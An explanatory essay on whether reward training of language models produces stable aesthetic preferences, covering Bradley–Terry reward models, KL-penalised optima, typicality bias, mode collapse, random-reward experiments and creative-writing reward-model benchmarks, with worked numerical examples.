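# Whether learned objectives can produce stable aesthetic preferences in AI systems

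## What a stable aesthetic preference is, and when an objective is silent

Developers train language models and image generators partly by having people, or other models standing in for them, compare the quality of outputs. Training then makes the preferred kind of output more likely. These comparisons usually settle which of two answers to a sum or two computer programs is better, but they often don't settle which of two poems, colour schemes or names is better, and the system must still produce something. An aesthetic preference is a disposition to choose or produce one style, form or content over another when neither is more correct or more useful. The term does not imply that the system enjoys anything. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether models have such dispositions and how stable they are.

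Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, for a list of 200 fictional cities. The first two were Silverglade and Veridian Bay. Either would suit a fantasy novel, and no fact about the world makes one more correct than the other. Suppose a model is asked which of the two it prefers and answers "Silverglade". That single answer is weak evidence of a preference. The model may have picked the name that came first in the question or in the alphabet. It may also have picked at random, since language models normally sample their words from a probability distribution. Even a model that picks Silverglade every time might never use the name in a story of its own. In each of these cases one might say that the model prefers Silverglade, but this may be true in only some of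 them.

### How a model gets its objective

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. This objective favours whatever writers tended to write, regardless of quality, so a newly pretrained model already gives some city names much higher probabilities than others. Many image generators start in a similar way, by learning to recover captioned pictures from noisy versions.

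Judgements of quality come afterwards. Blumer and colleagues list the usual sources: human ratings and expert-written examples, ratings by other models, and automatic checks such as software tests or machine-verified proofs. When the source is a set of comparisons, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to give each output a score r. The standard link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired contests:

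P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If Silverglade has a score of 2 and Veridian Bay a score of 1, the exponent is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula predicts that a judge will pick Silverglade about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages fit the judges' actual picks as well as possible.

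The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Without a constraint, this tends to produce strange text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities depart from those of a reference model, usually the same model before reward training. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this departure, where β sets the strength of the penalty. When two outputs score equally, the penalty still pulls the model towards the reference model's odds between them. Some image generators go through a similar stage, using a score that predicts how much people will like a picture. In all these cases the system has a learned objective, a training target that comes from examples or judgements rather than a written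 rule.

### How an objective can fail to settle a choice

A learned objective is silent on a choice when it does not settle it, and this can happen for quite different reasons.

The simplest case of a silent objective is a tie in reward. For example, two programs that pass every test both earn full marks, even if they name their variables differently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores give each program a 50% chance of being preferred over the other.

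Often, though, no judge has labelled a particular comparison, such as Silverglade against Veridian Bay. The reward model will still return two numbers, say 1.3 and 0.9, because it computes a score for any text it receives, and the formula will turn that gap into a 60% chance that Silverglade wins. That 60% is an extrapolation from judges' comparisons of other things. A different reward function could fit those comparisons equally well while reversing the order, a condition known as underspecification. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell that the training data left the order unsettled.

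Pooling votes can also hide disagreement between judges. *Individual and group modelling of aesthetic judgment strategies* (Jacobsen, 2004) collected beauty judgements of unfamiliar graphic patterns from 34 students who were not artists, and modelled each student separately. The students differed markedly in which features made a pattern beautiful to them. If the votes of a hundred such people are pooled, and fifty firmly favour Silverglade while fifty firmly favour Veridian Bay, the best-fitting gap in scores is zero, the same as if all hundred had guessed. A 60:40 split produces a gap of about 0.4, and reinforcement learning then pushes every user's outputs towards the majority's taste.

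The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes indifference, a judgement that two things are equal in value, from incompleteness, where someone has no ranking of the two. A reward tie resembles indifference. An unlabelled pair is a case of incompleteness, arguably of the kind the article calls "multiply resolvable", where the gap could be filled in several ways and nothing already in place determines which. When judges are split, each may have a definite ranking, but the group has no single ranking.

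A reward model erases these differences. It gives each output a single number, so for a given prompt its scores always rank all outputs in one complete order, with ties allowed but no cycles, whatever state the judges were in. If a language model's choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, they cannot simply reproduce the reward model's order.

### Producing and choosing

Some of what looks like a model's taste appears only when it produces an answer without being given options. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) studied the request "Give me a number between 1 and 30", which has thirty equally valid answers. They define preference as the way a model spreads its probability over the valid answers in a given context. In one of their measurements, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, put 79% of its probability on 17, and a related variant put 82%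 there. The larger Qwen3-8B split its probability between 15 (53%) and 17 (47%). These percentages are shares among the thirty numbers, measured after the model's own opening words, so they don't show how often a user would see each number. They do show that an arbitrary choice can be very lopsided and that closely related models can favour different numbers. Huang and Liu leave open how training produced the lopsidedness.

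This is a habit of production, and it may reflect little more than how often a word or digit follows the preceding text in the training data. Asking a model to choose between two options it is shown can give different results. A model might name half the cities it invents Silverglade, yet pick Veridian Bay whenever it is offered both names. Both patterns are dispositions that deserve explanation, but each is poor evidence for the other.

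### Testing for stability

The obvious first test is to repeat the question in fresh conversations, but a model that chose by coin toss would still pick Silverglade at least eight times in ten in about one series out of eighteen. Some experimenters avoid this noise by making the model always give its likeliest answer, but that discards the information they want. Huang and Liu point out that a repeated answer under this setting does not show that the probability is concentrated. For example, Qwen3-8B would output 15 every time, even though its probabilities favor 15 by only 53 to 47.

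Reordering guards against position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears. A model that always picks the first name passes the repetition test perfectly, but if the experimenter also swaps the names, it picks each one half the time across both orders. Blumer and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders.

They also put each pair to the model in 50 wordings. Rewording is harder to interpret than reordering because a paraphrase can change the question. One wording asks of the two names, "which one would you put first?", and Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered with the name that comes first alphabetically. That is a sensible answer to a question about order, but it is not evidence about taste. When a choice flips under a new wording, researchers need to check the wording before calling the preference unstable.

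Researchers can also check for cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Three items are too few for this check, because only two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles, so a model that chooses at random passes three times in four. With many items, researchers can compute the smallest share of choices they would have to reverse to get one consistent ranking, as Blumer and colleagues do. A cycle doesn't prove that the choices are random, because each choice in it can have a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on preferences describes a buyer with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, with everything else equal.

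Changing the context means asking the same thing after an unrelated conversation, in another language, or in the middle of a longer task. Here too, variation counts against stability only when the change should make no difference to which name is better. A model that picks Silverglade in general can still have a stable preference if it picks Veridian Bay for a story about fishermen, because "Bay" suits the story.

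All of these tests leave the model's weights unchanged, but developers keep training their models. A preference that disappears after fine-tuning on unrelated material is stable only in a weak sense, so testing for stability must also include training the model further and repeating the tests.

Finally, a stable preference may or may not affect what the system makes. A stated preference is what a model reports it would choose, whereas a revealed preference is what it chooses when it must then carry out the choice, for instance by writing a story set in the city it picked. A model can pass every test based on questions and still show no trace of the preference in its work. Because passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another, calling a preference "stable" means little without specifying what it was stable under.

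### A disposition to choose, or a judgement of beauty

Whether a disposition that passes such tests counts as taste depends partly on what a preference is. Behaviourists, following a proposal that the economist Paul Samuelson made in 1938, define preference in terms of choice. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, and that an observer can describe the behaviour of some things, including machines, as a ranking even though no such state lies behind it. According to the encyclopedia, functionalists identify a preference by its role in producing behaviour, and treat it as real to the extent that the best theory of that behaviour needs it. The functionalist view suggests crediting a model with a liking for soft-sounding names if doing so predicts its choices among new names better than position and alphabetical order do.

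Philosophers have traditionally required more of an aesthetic judgement. Hume argues in *Of the Standard of Taste* that beauty belongs to sentiment and is not a quality in objects, though objects have qualities fitted to produce the sentiment. Kant set two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) takes as its starting point. A judgement of taste rests on a felt pleasure or displeasure, and the person making it claims that it is correct and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. Liking Canary wine meets the first condition but not the second, since nobody thinks that a person who dislikes the wine is mistaken.

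Behavioural evidence can establish a disposition to choose but not the pleasure, because the same choices could occur with or without it. Such evidence can partly test the claim to correctness, since a chooser who makes that claim ought to have grounds that can be checked. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects leather and the other iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong. An experimenter can check a model's grounds in a similar way. If its stated reason for choosing Silverglade is the name's soft sound, it should also favour other soft-sounding names, and it should choose Silverglade less often when the experimenter hardens the consonants. The explanation alone is weak evidence. Blumer and colleagues cite work by Turpin and others (2023) showing that the reasoning a model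 writes out does not necessarily match the basis of its decision.

Hume thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton, but he allowed that tastes are equal "where the objects seem near an equality". Many of the choices a model faces when its objective is silent are of this kind. Nobody has to defend preferring Silverglade to Veridian Bay, so a model that can't defend such a preference is no worse off than a person.

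### How stable people's tastes are

Human aesthetic preferences are a modest standard for stability, because they shift even within two weeks. *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* (Pugach, Leder and Graham, 2017) analysed data from 76 people aged 3 to 99, who ranked four sets of eight paintings and photographs from least to most favourite, then ranked them again two weeks later. Random rankings would have moved each picture by about 2.6 places on average, while the participants moved them by about 1.4. Undergraduates, the most consistent group, moved each picture by slightly more than one place on average, and children under seven by about two.

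The same paper reports a mean rank correlation of only 0.27 between the two sessions, where 1 means identical rankings. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because rankings of eight items that differ by 1.4 places per item would normally correlate at 0.6 or above. A correlation in that range would also fit better with the earlier studies that Pugach and colleagues review, which found correlations of around 0.6 to 0.7 for preferences among geometric shapes over five months and 0.74 for ratings of facial attractiveness over one week. It seems safest to take 0.6 to 0.75 as ordinary human consistency over weeks or months, though the 0.27 is a reason to think it may be lower.

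Memory complicates the comparison between people and models. Höfel and Jacobsen (2003), in *Temporal stability and consistency of aesthetic judgments of beauty*, found that non-artists' judgements of graphic patterns became markedly less stable over several months. When a pattern was repeated within the same task, people answered consistently, but apparently without judging it afresh. A model that can see its earlier answer in the conversation may do the same, which is why questions are repeated in separate conversations. The nearest human equivalent to a model with no record of the first session may be the dementia patients in studies that Pugach and colleagues discuss. These patients remembered the pictures much less well than healthy people of the same age, but their rankings were about as stable for many types of picture.

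A person has new experiences in the two weeks between tests, while a model's weights can stay fixed. If such a model answers the same questions much the same way on different days, that doesn't show its taste is more stable than ours. It is fairer to compare the human figures with how well a model agrees with itself after its context has changed or its developers have trained it further. On that measure, a correlation of 0.7 would put it level with most people.

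## What optimisation does with two equally rewarded outputs

In a small example, we can calculate exactly what training should do with two outputs that earn the same reward. Suppose a model is asked to invent a city and can give only three answers. Before reward training, it answers Silverglade (output A) with probability 0.36, Veridian Bay (B) with probability 0.24 and Paris (C) with probability 0.40. The two invented names each earn a reward of 1, while Paris earns 0 because it already exists. A starts out 1.5 times as likely as B, even though they earn the same reward.

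### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where r(y) is the reward of output y, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and log is the natural logarithm. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one output to another can't raise the total. This requires r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to have the same value for every output, and solving for π gives

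π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an output's probability by exp(2), about 7.39, and a reward of 0 leaves it alone. The three products are 2.66, 1.77 and 0.40. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.55 for Silverglade, 0.37 for Veridian Bay and 0.08 for Paris.

Paris has lost most of its probability, but the probabilities of the two invented names have grown by the same factor, so A is still 1.5 times as likely as B. Lowering β to 0.1 nearly eliminates Paris and leaves A at 0.60 and B at 0.40, which is the same ratio. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves that, at the optimum, equally rewarded outputs keep the ratio they had in the pretrained reference model, whatever the value of β.

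Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, regard even this as a bias, because the KL penalty carries the reference model's odds into the trained model whatever the judges thought. They replace the penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability out, so the optimum depends only on the reward. In the example, their optimum is 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, which makes A and B equally likely. The odds of 1.5 therefore come from the decision to penalise departures from the reference model.

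Exact ties are common when the reward comes from an automatic check, but a learned reward model rarely gives two outputs the same score, and even a small gap can greatly change their probabilities. At the optimum, the ratio of A's probability to B's is their ratio under the reference model times exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring output more than 10^43 times as likely as a rival that was equally probable under the reference model. Xiao and colleagues point out that when training has no penalty, the optimum produces only the majority's choice, even if judges split 51% to 49% between two answers.

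This matters most for pairs that no judge ever compared. If a reward model scores such a pair 1.3 and 0.9, as in the earlier example, then at β = 0.1 the gap multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output by about 55, so an accidental difference in how the reward model extrapolates could produce a strong leaning.

### When judges reward the familiar

Judges may also break ties in a consistent direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and so give it higher marks even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and use a pretrained model's own probabilities as the measure of how typical a text is. Leaving out a noise term, the reward becomes

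r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the output and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum brings in a second copy of the reference probability:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)·exp(r_true(y)/β)

Silverglade and Veridian Bay have the same true reward, so the ratio of their probabilities is now 1.5 raised to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the ratio is 1.5 squared, or 2.25. When α is four times β, it is 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. This turns a mild leaning in the pretrained model into a strong one without requiring the judges to care about either name in particular. With α and β both at 0.5, Paris is also slightly more likely than it was without the bias (0.10 instead of 0.08), because it was the most typical answer of the three.

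A small α is enough if β is also small. With α = 0.57, judges would pick Silverglade over Veridian Bay about 56% of the time, a majority that would be hard to notice in a small sample of votes. With β = 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7 and the ratio about 15.

That value of α is one of two that Zhang and colleagues estimated from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and computed how probable each response was under two large pretrained models. They then fitted α, treating correctness as the true quality and helpfulness as the reward. The estimates were 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base. Such values would be very unlikely if raters were indifferent to typicality.

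The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is less certain. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or organisation, and if clear writing is also more typical, α partly reflects real quality. The fit also used the average log-probability per word fragment, while the exponent formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. The two are the same for one-fragment answers, but for two answers of 200 fragments each, the exponent shrinks to 1 + α/(200β). With α = 0.57, that is about 1.3 at β = 0.01 and 3.9 at β = 0.001. So the estimate alone is not enough to work out how much sharper the distribution over finished poems would be.

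Still, sharpening could explain some very lopsided habits, such as the unexplained 79% that Qwen3-4B put on the number 17 in Huang and Liu's study. If a pretrained model gave 17 a share of 10% and spread the rest evenly over the other 29 numbers, an exponent of 4 would raise 17 to 79%. The exponent and starting shares are invented, so this shows only that sharpening can produce a skew this large.

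### How the ratio moves during training

The optimum describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and real training may stop well short of it or never head there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path instead. They consider a system that maximises average reward by small, noise-free steps, with a separate adjustable score behind each output's probability. Their theorem states that

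rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where p_i is the current probability of output i and a_i is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. The probabilities appear on the right because the system learns about an output only when it produces it, so it makes larger total updates for outputs it produces more often.

At the start of the example the average reward is 0.6, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.4. The push on A is 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the push on B is 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is positive, so A gains on B even though their rewards are identical. (The paper's abstract describes the log-ratio as changing in proportion to the difference in reward, which would leave tied outputs alone. The theorem itself shows that it doesn't.)

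From here Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially. For exact ties, the theorem supports only part of this. Their argument lets A's advantage stay constant while its probability rises, but in the example the advantage shrinks as the model gives an invented name more often, because its average reward gets closer to 1. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the advantage of A and B equals the probability of C, so the difference in push is (p_A − p_B)·p_C, which shrinks towards zero as Paris disappears.

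Solving the equations for the example gives the following path, in arbitrary units of training time.

| Probability of C | Training time | Ratio of A to B | Ratio if the first push had stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 66 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 0.001 | 570 | 10.7 | about a trillion |

The ratio keeps growing without limit, but in the long run only as fast as the square root of training time, so each doubling takes about four times as long as the one before. By the time Paris has fallen to 1%, Silverglade leads by about four to one, which is a considerable leaning to develop from a tie but far from collapse.

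A KL penalty changes the result again. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation "as long as the objective remains expected return", but with the penalty the objective is no longer expected return alone. The ratio still rises at first, because the penalty is zero while the model equals its reference. As A's probability grows relative to B's, the penalty lowers A's reward more than B's, and the ratio eventually returns to 1.5. How well this works depends on β. Suppose that A has reached 100 times the probability of B. At β = 0.001, B's reward after the penalty is then only about 0.004 higher than A's, where an acceptable answer earns 1, and a difference that small could take a very long time to bring the ratio back to 1.5.

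Real training runs often collapse to one output. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either digit in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single digit, usually 1, which was likelier before training. Yet by a theorem in the same paper, the optimum for this task preserves the original odds between the two digits. The collapse probably results from the path training takes and the noise along it. Real training uses small batches of samples, so a digit that gets ahead by luck gets more updates. Training also stops long before a weak penalty could restore the balance. The few runs that settled on 2 fit this explanation, since neither the optimum nor the noise-free path would take a model from favouring 1 to producing only 2.

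Sinha and colleagues saw something similar in a grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. The agent reached both early in training, but ended up going almost always to the one with more routes. They also trained Gemma-3 4B, an open Google model, on puzzles with many valid solutions, this time with a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The ordinary method recovered 16% of the valid solutions to causal puzzles and 32% to a spatial task. Dividing each reward by how often the solution appeared in the batch raised these to 44% and 90%.

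GX-Chen and colleagues use a different remedy. They raise the reward of acceptable but less probable outputs by just enough to offset their lower probability under the reference model. In the city example with β = 0.5, Veridian Bay would get a reward of 1.2 instead of 1. With this change, many of their runs produced 1s and 2s about equally often. If a bonus of that size removes a leaning, it's hard to see the leaning as part of what the original reward specified.

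### Training on random rewards

A purer test is to make the reward uninformative by giving every answer the same chance of earning a point. Every answer then has the same expected reward, so the optimum under a KL penalty is the reference model. Training shouldn't change the model systematically.

Optimisation can make an output more common even when the rewards do not favour it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards reflected correct answers. The model also often wrote code as part of its reasoning without running it. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% after training on uninformative rewards.

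Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a training safeguard that limits how far an update can move a word fragment's probability from its previous value. With a limit of 20%, a fragment at 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before the clip cuts off the update. For a fragment at 0.90 the ceiling is 1.08, which is higher than any probability can be, so the clip never limits its rise. Random rewards push common and rare fragments up and down without favouring either, but the clip blocks some of the upward pushes on rare ones only. As a result, training strengthens whatever the model already tended to do.

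Since then, the dispute has mostly been about what caused the gain in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, sets out three competing explanations and treats the question as open. The first is clipping. The second is contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given 60% of the text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) accordingly treats the improvement as a switch from reasoning to memorised answers and tries to find which layers of the network produce it. The third explanation is model strength. Its proponents argue that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal, and they report gains on models outside the Qwen family.

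Another criticism, from Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, is that papers of this kind sometimes compare trained models with baselines that could have been improved simply by using a better prompt. Shao and colleagues' follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, gives this some support. An irrelevant-looking prompt alone improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, so the model evidently had much of the ability already.

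The rise in the code habit matters more to the question of taste than the gain in scores, and the objections mostly don't undermine it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) confirms that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs more deterministic, but finds that this alone doesn't explain better scores. The effect also depends heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues often found no gain in score for the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

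*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the learner matters. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one after training on another 5 billion tokens. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but their results differed, so the difference must come from what each model had already learned.

### Where collapse does not happen

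The evidence on whether reward training narrows a model's outputs is mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a learned reward model. Ordinary training reduced one measure of variety in meaning from 0.220 to about 0.193. The average number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed (4.01 before, 3.96 or 3.88 after, depending on the method), while variety in wording increased.

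Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared the diversity of model and human answers by measuring how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. They divided the model's match rate by the human rate, so a ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. On survey questions, three of their four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they scored structural similarity instead of exact matches, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

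This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The result shows that language models are not inherently narrow and that training can correct narrowness when the target is a varied population, but it does not show that reward training would do the same. Skobelev and colleagues note that no amount of preference data removes the distortions of reward training, because they come from the objective. More votes for Silverglade and Veridian Bay would make the estimate of α more accurate but would not reduce α.

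The coincidence measure also needs careful interpretation when rewards are tied. In the city example, two answers from the reference model match about 35% of the time, compared with about 44% for the model trained with β = 0.5. This loss of diversity comes entirely from dropping Paris. The trained model is no more likely than the reference model to choose Silverglade over the equally rewarded city.

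### A preference, or only a sharper distribution

Sharpening can make a model's choices look much more decisive. In a trial of ten answers that each name either Silverglade or Veridian Bay, the chance that at least eight name Silverglade is about 17% at the original ratio of 1.5 and about 90% at a ratio of 7.6. A model can therefore fail the repetition test before training and pass it comfortably afterwards, with no new information about either name. Someone who defines preference purely by choice would have to say that the preference has become stronger.

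The argument against that description is that the same change can be made without training. Language models have a temperature setting that controls how random their sampling is. For one-word answers, a temperature of 0.2 raises every probability to the fifth power before rescaling, which also increases the ratio from 1.5 to 7.6. Few people would say that a user who lowers the temperature has given the model a taste for Silverglade, and it's not obvious why making the same change through the weights should give it one.

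The result also depends on the form of the request. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time. When asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gives five different ones. Across creative writing tasks, this kind of request increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. This shows that the model can still produce the alternatives after training, and that repeating one answer to one kind of request is weak evidence of a general preference. It doesn't prove that the model has no favourite, because a request for five jokes invites variety.

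A leaning that comes from typicality can still be systematic. If a model reliably favours the more expected of two names, metaphors or endings, we can predict its choices in cases nobody has tested, and on the functionalist view that is a reason to call the leaning a preference. But the preference would be for conventionality, and the model would favour Silverglade only because it is the more conventional name. Models pretrained on similar text would lean the same way, which may partly explain why different models write similar essays. A model that judges its own drafts could also repeat the sharpening with each round.

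The formula for the optimum suggests a way to distinguish sharpening from a leaning added by training. For tied outputs, pure sharpening multiplies the reference model's log-odds by a constant and adds nothing to them. An experimenter could collect many pairs of equally acceptable names and plot the trained model's log-odds against the reference model's. If sharpening is the whole explanation, the points should lie near a straight line through the origin, and the trained model should never systematically reverse the reference model's order. If soft-sounding names consistently sit above the line, or if the trained model now favours Veridian Bay, then training has added a leaning, and the reward model is the place to look for its source.

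## Reward models that judge creative writing

When the judges' comparisons don't settle which of two poems is better, the reward model's scores must depend on something else, such as its initial weights.

### Two reward models that fit the same data

Suppose that judges compare pairs of poems, and that in every pair the preferred poem rhymes and is short, while the other poem does neither. A very simple reward model could score each poem as

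r = a·(1 if it rhymes) + b·(1 if it is short)

so the preferred poem wins every pair by a + b. One training run might end with a = 2 and b = 0, which rewards only rhyme, and another with a = 0 and b = 2, which rewards only brevity. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both predict that a judge will pick the short rhymed poem 88% of the time. Testing them on more pairs of the same kind would never reveal a difference. But if the choice is between a long rhymed poem and a short unrhymed one, the first model gives the rhymed poem an 88% chance of winning and the second gives it 12%.

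Suppose a reward model adds a to a poem's score if the poem is long and b if it is unrhymed, and it is trained only on pairs in which judges preferred a long unrhymed poem to a short rhymed one. These pairs don't show whether length or lack of rhyme matters more to the judges, and training on more of them doesn't help. Each pair raises a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If a begins at 0.5 and b at 0, they will be 1.25 and 0.75 by the time they add up to 2, and the model will give a long rhymed poem a 62% chance of being preferred to a short unrhymed one. That leaning comes from the starting weights, not the judges, and most of a real reward model's starting weights come from a pretrained language model. To learn which feature matters more to the judges, developers would need them to compare some long rhymed poems with short unrhymed ones.

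*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that models differing only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, can score equally well in testing but behave very differently on new kinds of input. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) showed the same for reward models, which agreed in testing but diverged once a language model was optimised against one of them.

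### A benchmark where correctness cannot decide

Most tests of reward models include pairs in which one answer is wrong or unsafe, so a high score on them is weak evidence of taste. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such differences from their benchmark, which has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts in eight genres: functional documents, promotional writing, non-fiction, fiction, humour, poetry, scripts and role-play.

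Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request. Automatic screening removed about 15% of the answers because they had serious grammatical errors, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the request. Trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative and fit to publish). A pair of answers entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths were not very different.

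This matching is looser than it sounds. The lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones. A text could score 1 for following a rigid template or for being in the wrong language. The median scores in Chinese were 3 for preferred texts and 1 for rejected ones, so some of those pairs probably tested competence as well as taste.

Ying and colleagues tested three types of model: sequence classifiers, which are the standard kind of reward model; generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict; and general-purpose language models asked to pick the better text. The table gives the average accuracy of each type, with the lowest and highest individual results in brackets. Guessing would give 50%.

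| Type | Models | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence classifiers | 4 | 52.3% (46.8–62.6) | 53.1% (51.2–55.6) |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 67.0% (56.8–81.8) | 62.1% (50.3–73.3) |
| General language models as judges | 14 | 55.5% (46.4–68.7) | 52.0% (42.0–62.7) |

Across both languages, the four sequence classifiers averaged 52.7%, which Ying and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from chance. That is true of the average, but RM-Mistral-7B chose correctly in 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs, which would almost never happen by guessing. Another of the four, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics, so its poor result with stories is unsurprising. Its English results also match those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B exactly in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out the English results for AceMath and Skywork raises the average to 54.7%, which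 is still low.

The two most quoted figures each describe a single model. The 81.8% attributed to generative reward models in the abstract is the English score of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The discussion section gives 62.5% as the best bilingual reward model's score, which is the English result for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B. That model scored 62.6% in Chinese. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B beat it in both languages, according to the paper's results, so 62.5% is not the upper limit for bilingual reward models.

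Written reasoning doesn't seem to explain the best result either. The other two generative models also generate reasoning before giving a verdict, but they scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy among the general-purpose judges.

Training data may matter more than the type of model. On another set of creative-writing comparisons, *UniCreative* (2026) reports about 78% agreement for the best models that classify without reasoning and 80.7% for its own reward model, which compares two texts and writes a critique. The comparisons also differ in whose taste they record. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses LitBench, a benchmark of 2,480 comparisons based on human judgements of Reddit stories. Ying and colleagues object that Reddit upvotes mix preference with popularity and timing. But their own English labels come from a panel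 of four people, and people differ widely in what they find beautiful.

### Results by genre

Individual models' scores vary greatly between genres. AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-play, and Ying and colleagues conclude that such models rely on brittle rules specific to each genre. But these percentages fit sets of only 11 poetry pairs and 13 role-play pairs, which would mean the model got 2 of 11 and 8 of 13 correct. Random guessing would get two or fewer of 11 correct about 3% of the time, so a few results like this are to be expected across 21 models, eight genres and two languages.

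On English scripts, 13 of the 14 general-purpose judges chose the annotators' favourite less than half the time. The percentages are consistent with a set of 23 pairs, which would mean that three of these judges chose the favourite in only 4 pairs. Random guessing would score that low or lower about once in 770 attempts. By the same count, RM-Mistral-7B agreed with the annotators on 18 of the 23 pairs.

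A model that guesses scores near 50%, so one that scores 17% must be responding fairly consistently to something the annotators disliked, or at least liked less. It is unclear what that was, and it could be peculiar to these 23 pairs. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), two models that judge with written rubrics averaged 60.3% and 63.2% on the benchmark. They scored 76% and 80% on poetry, but only 47.8% each on scripts.

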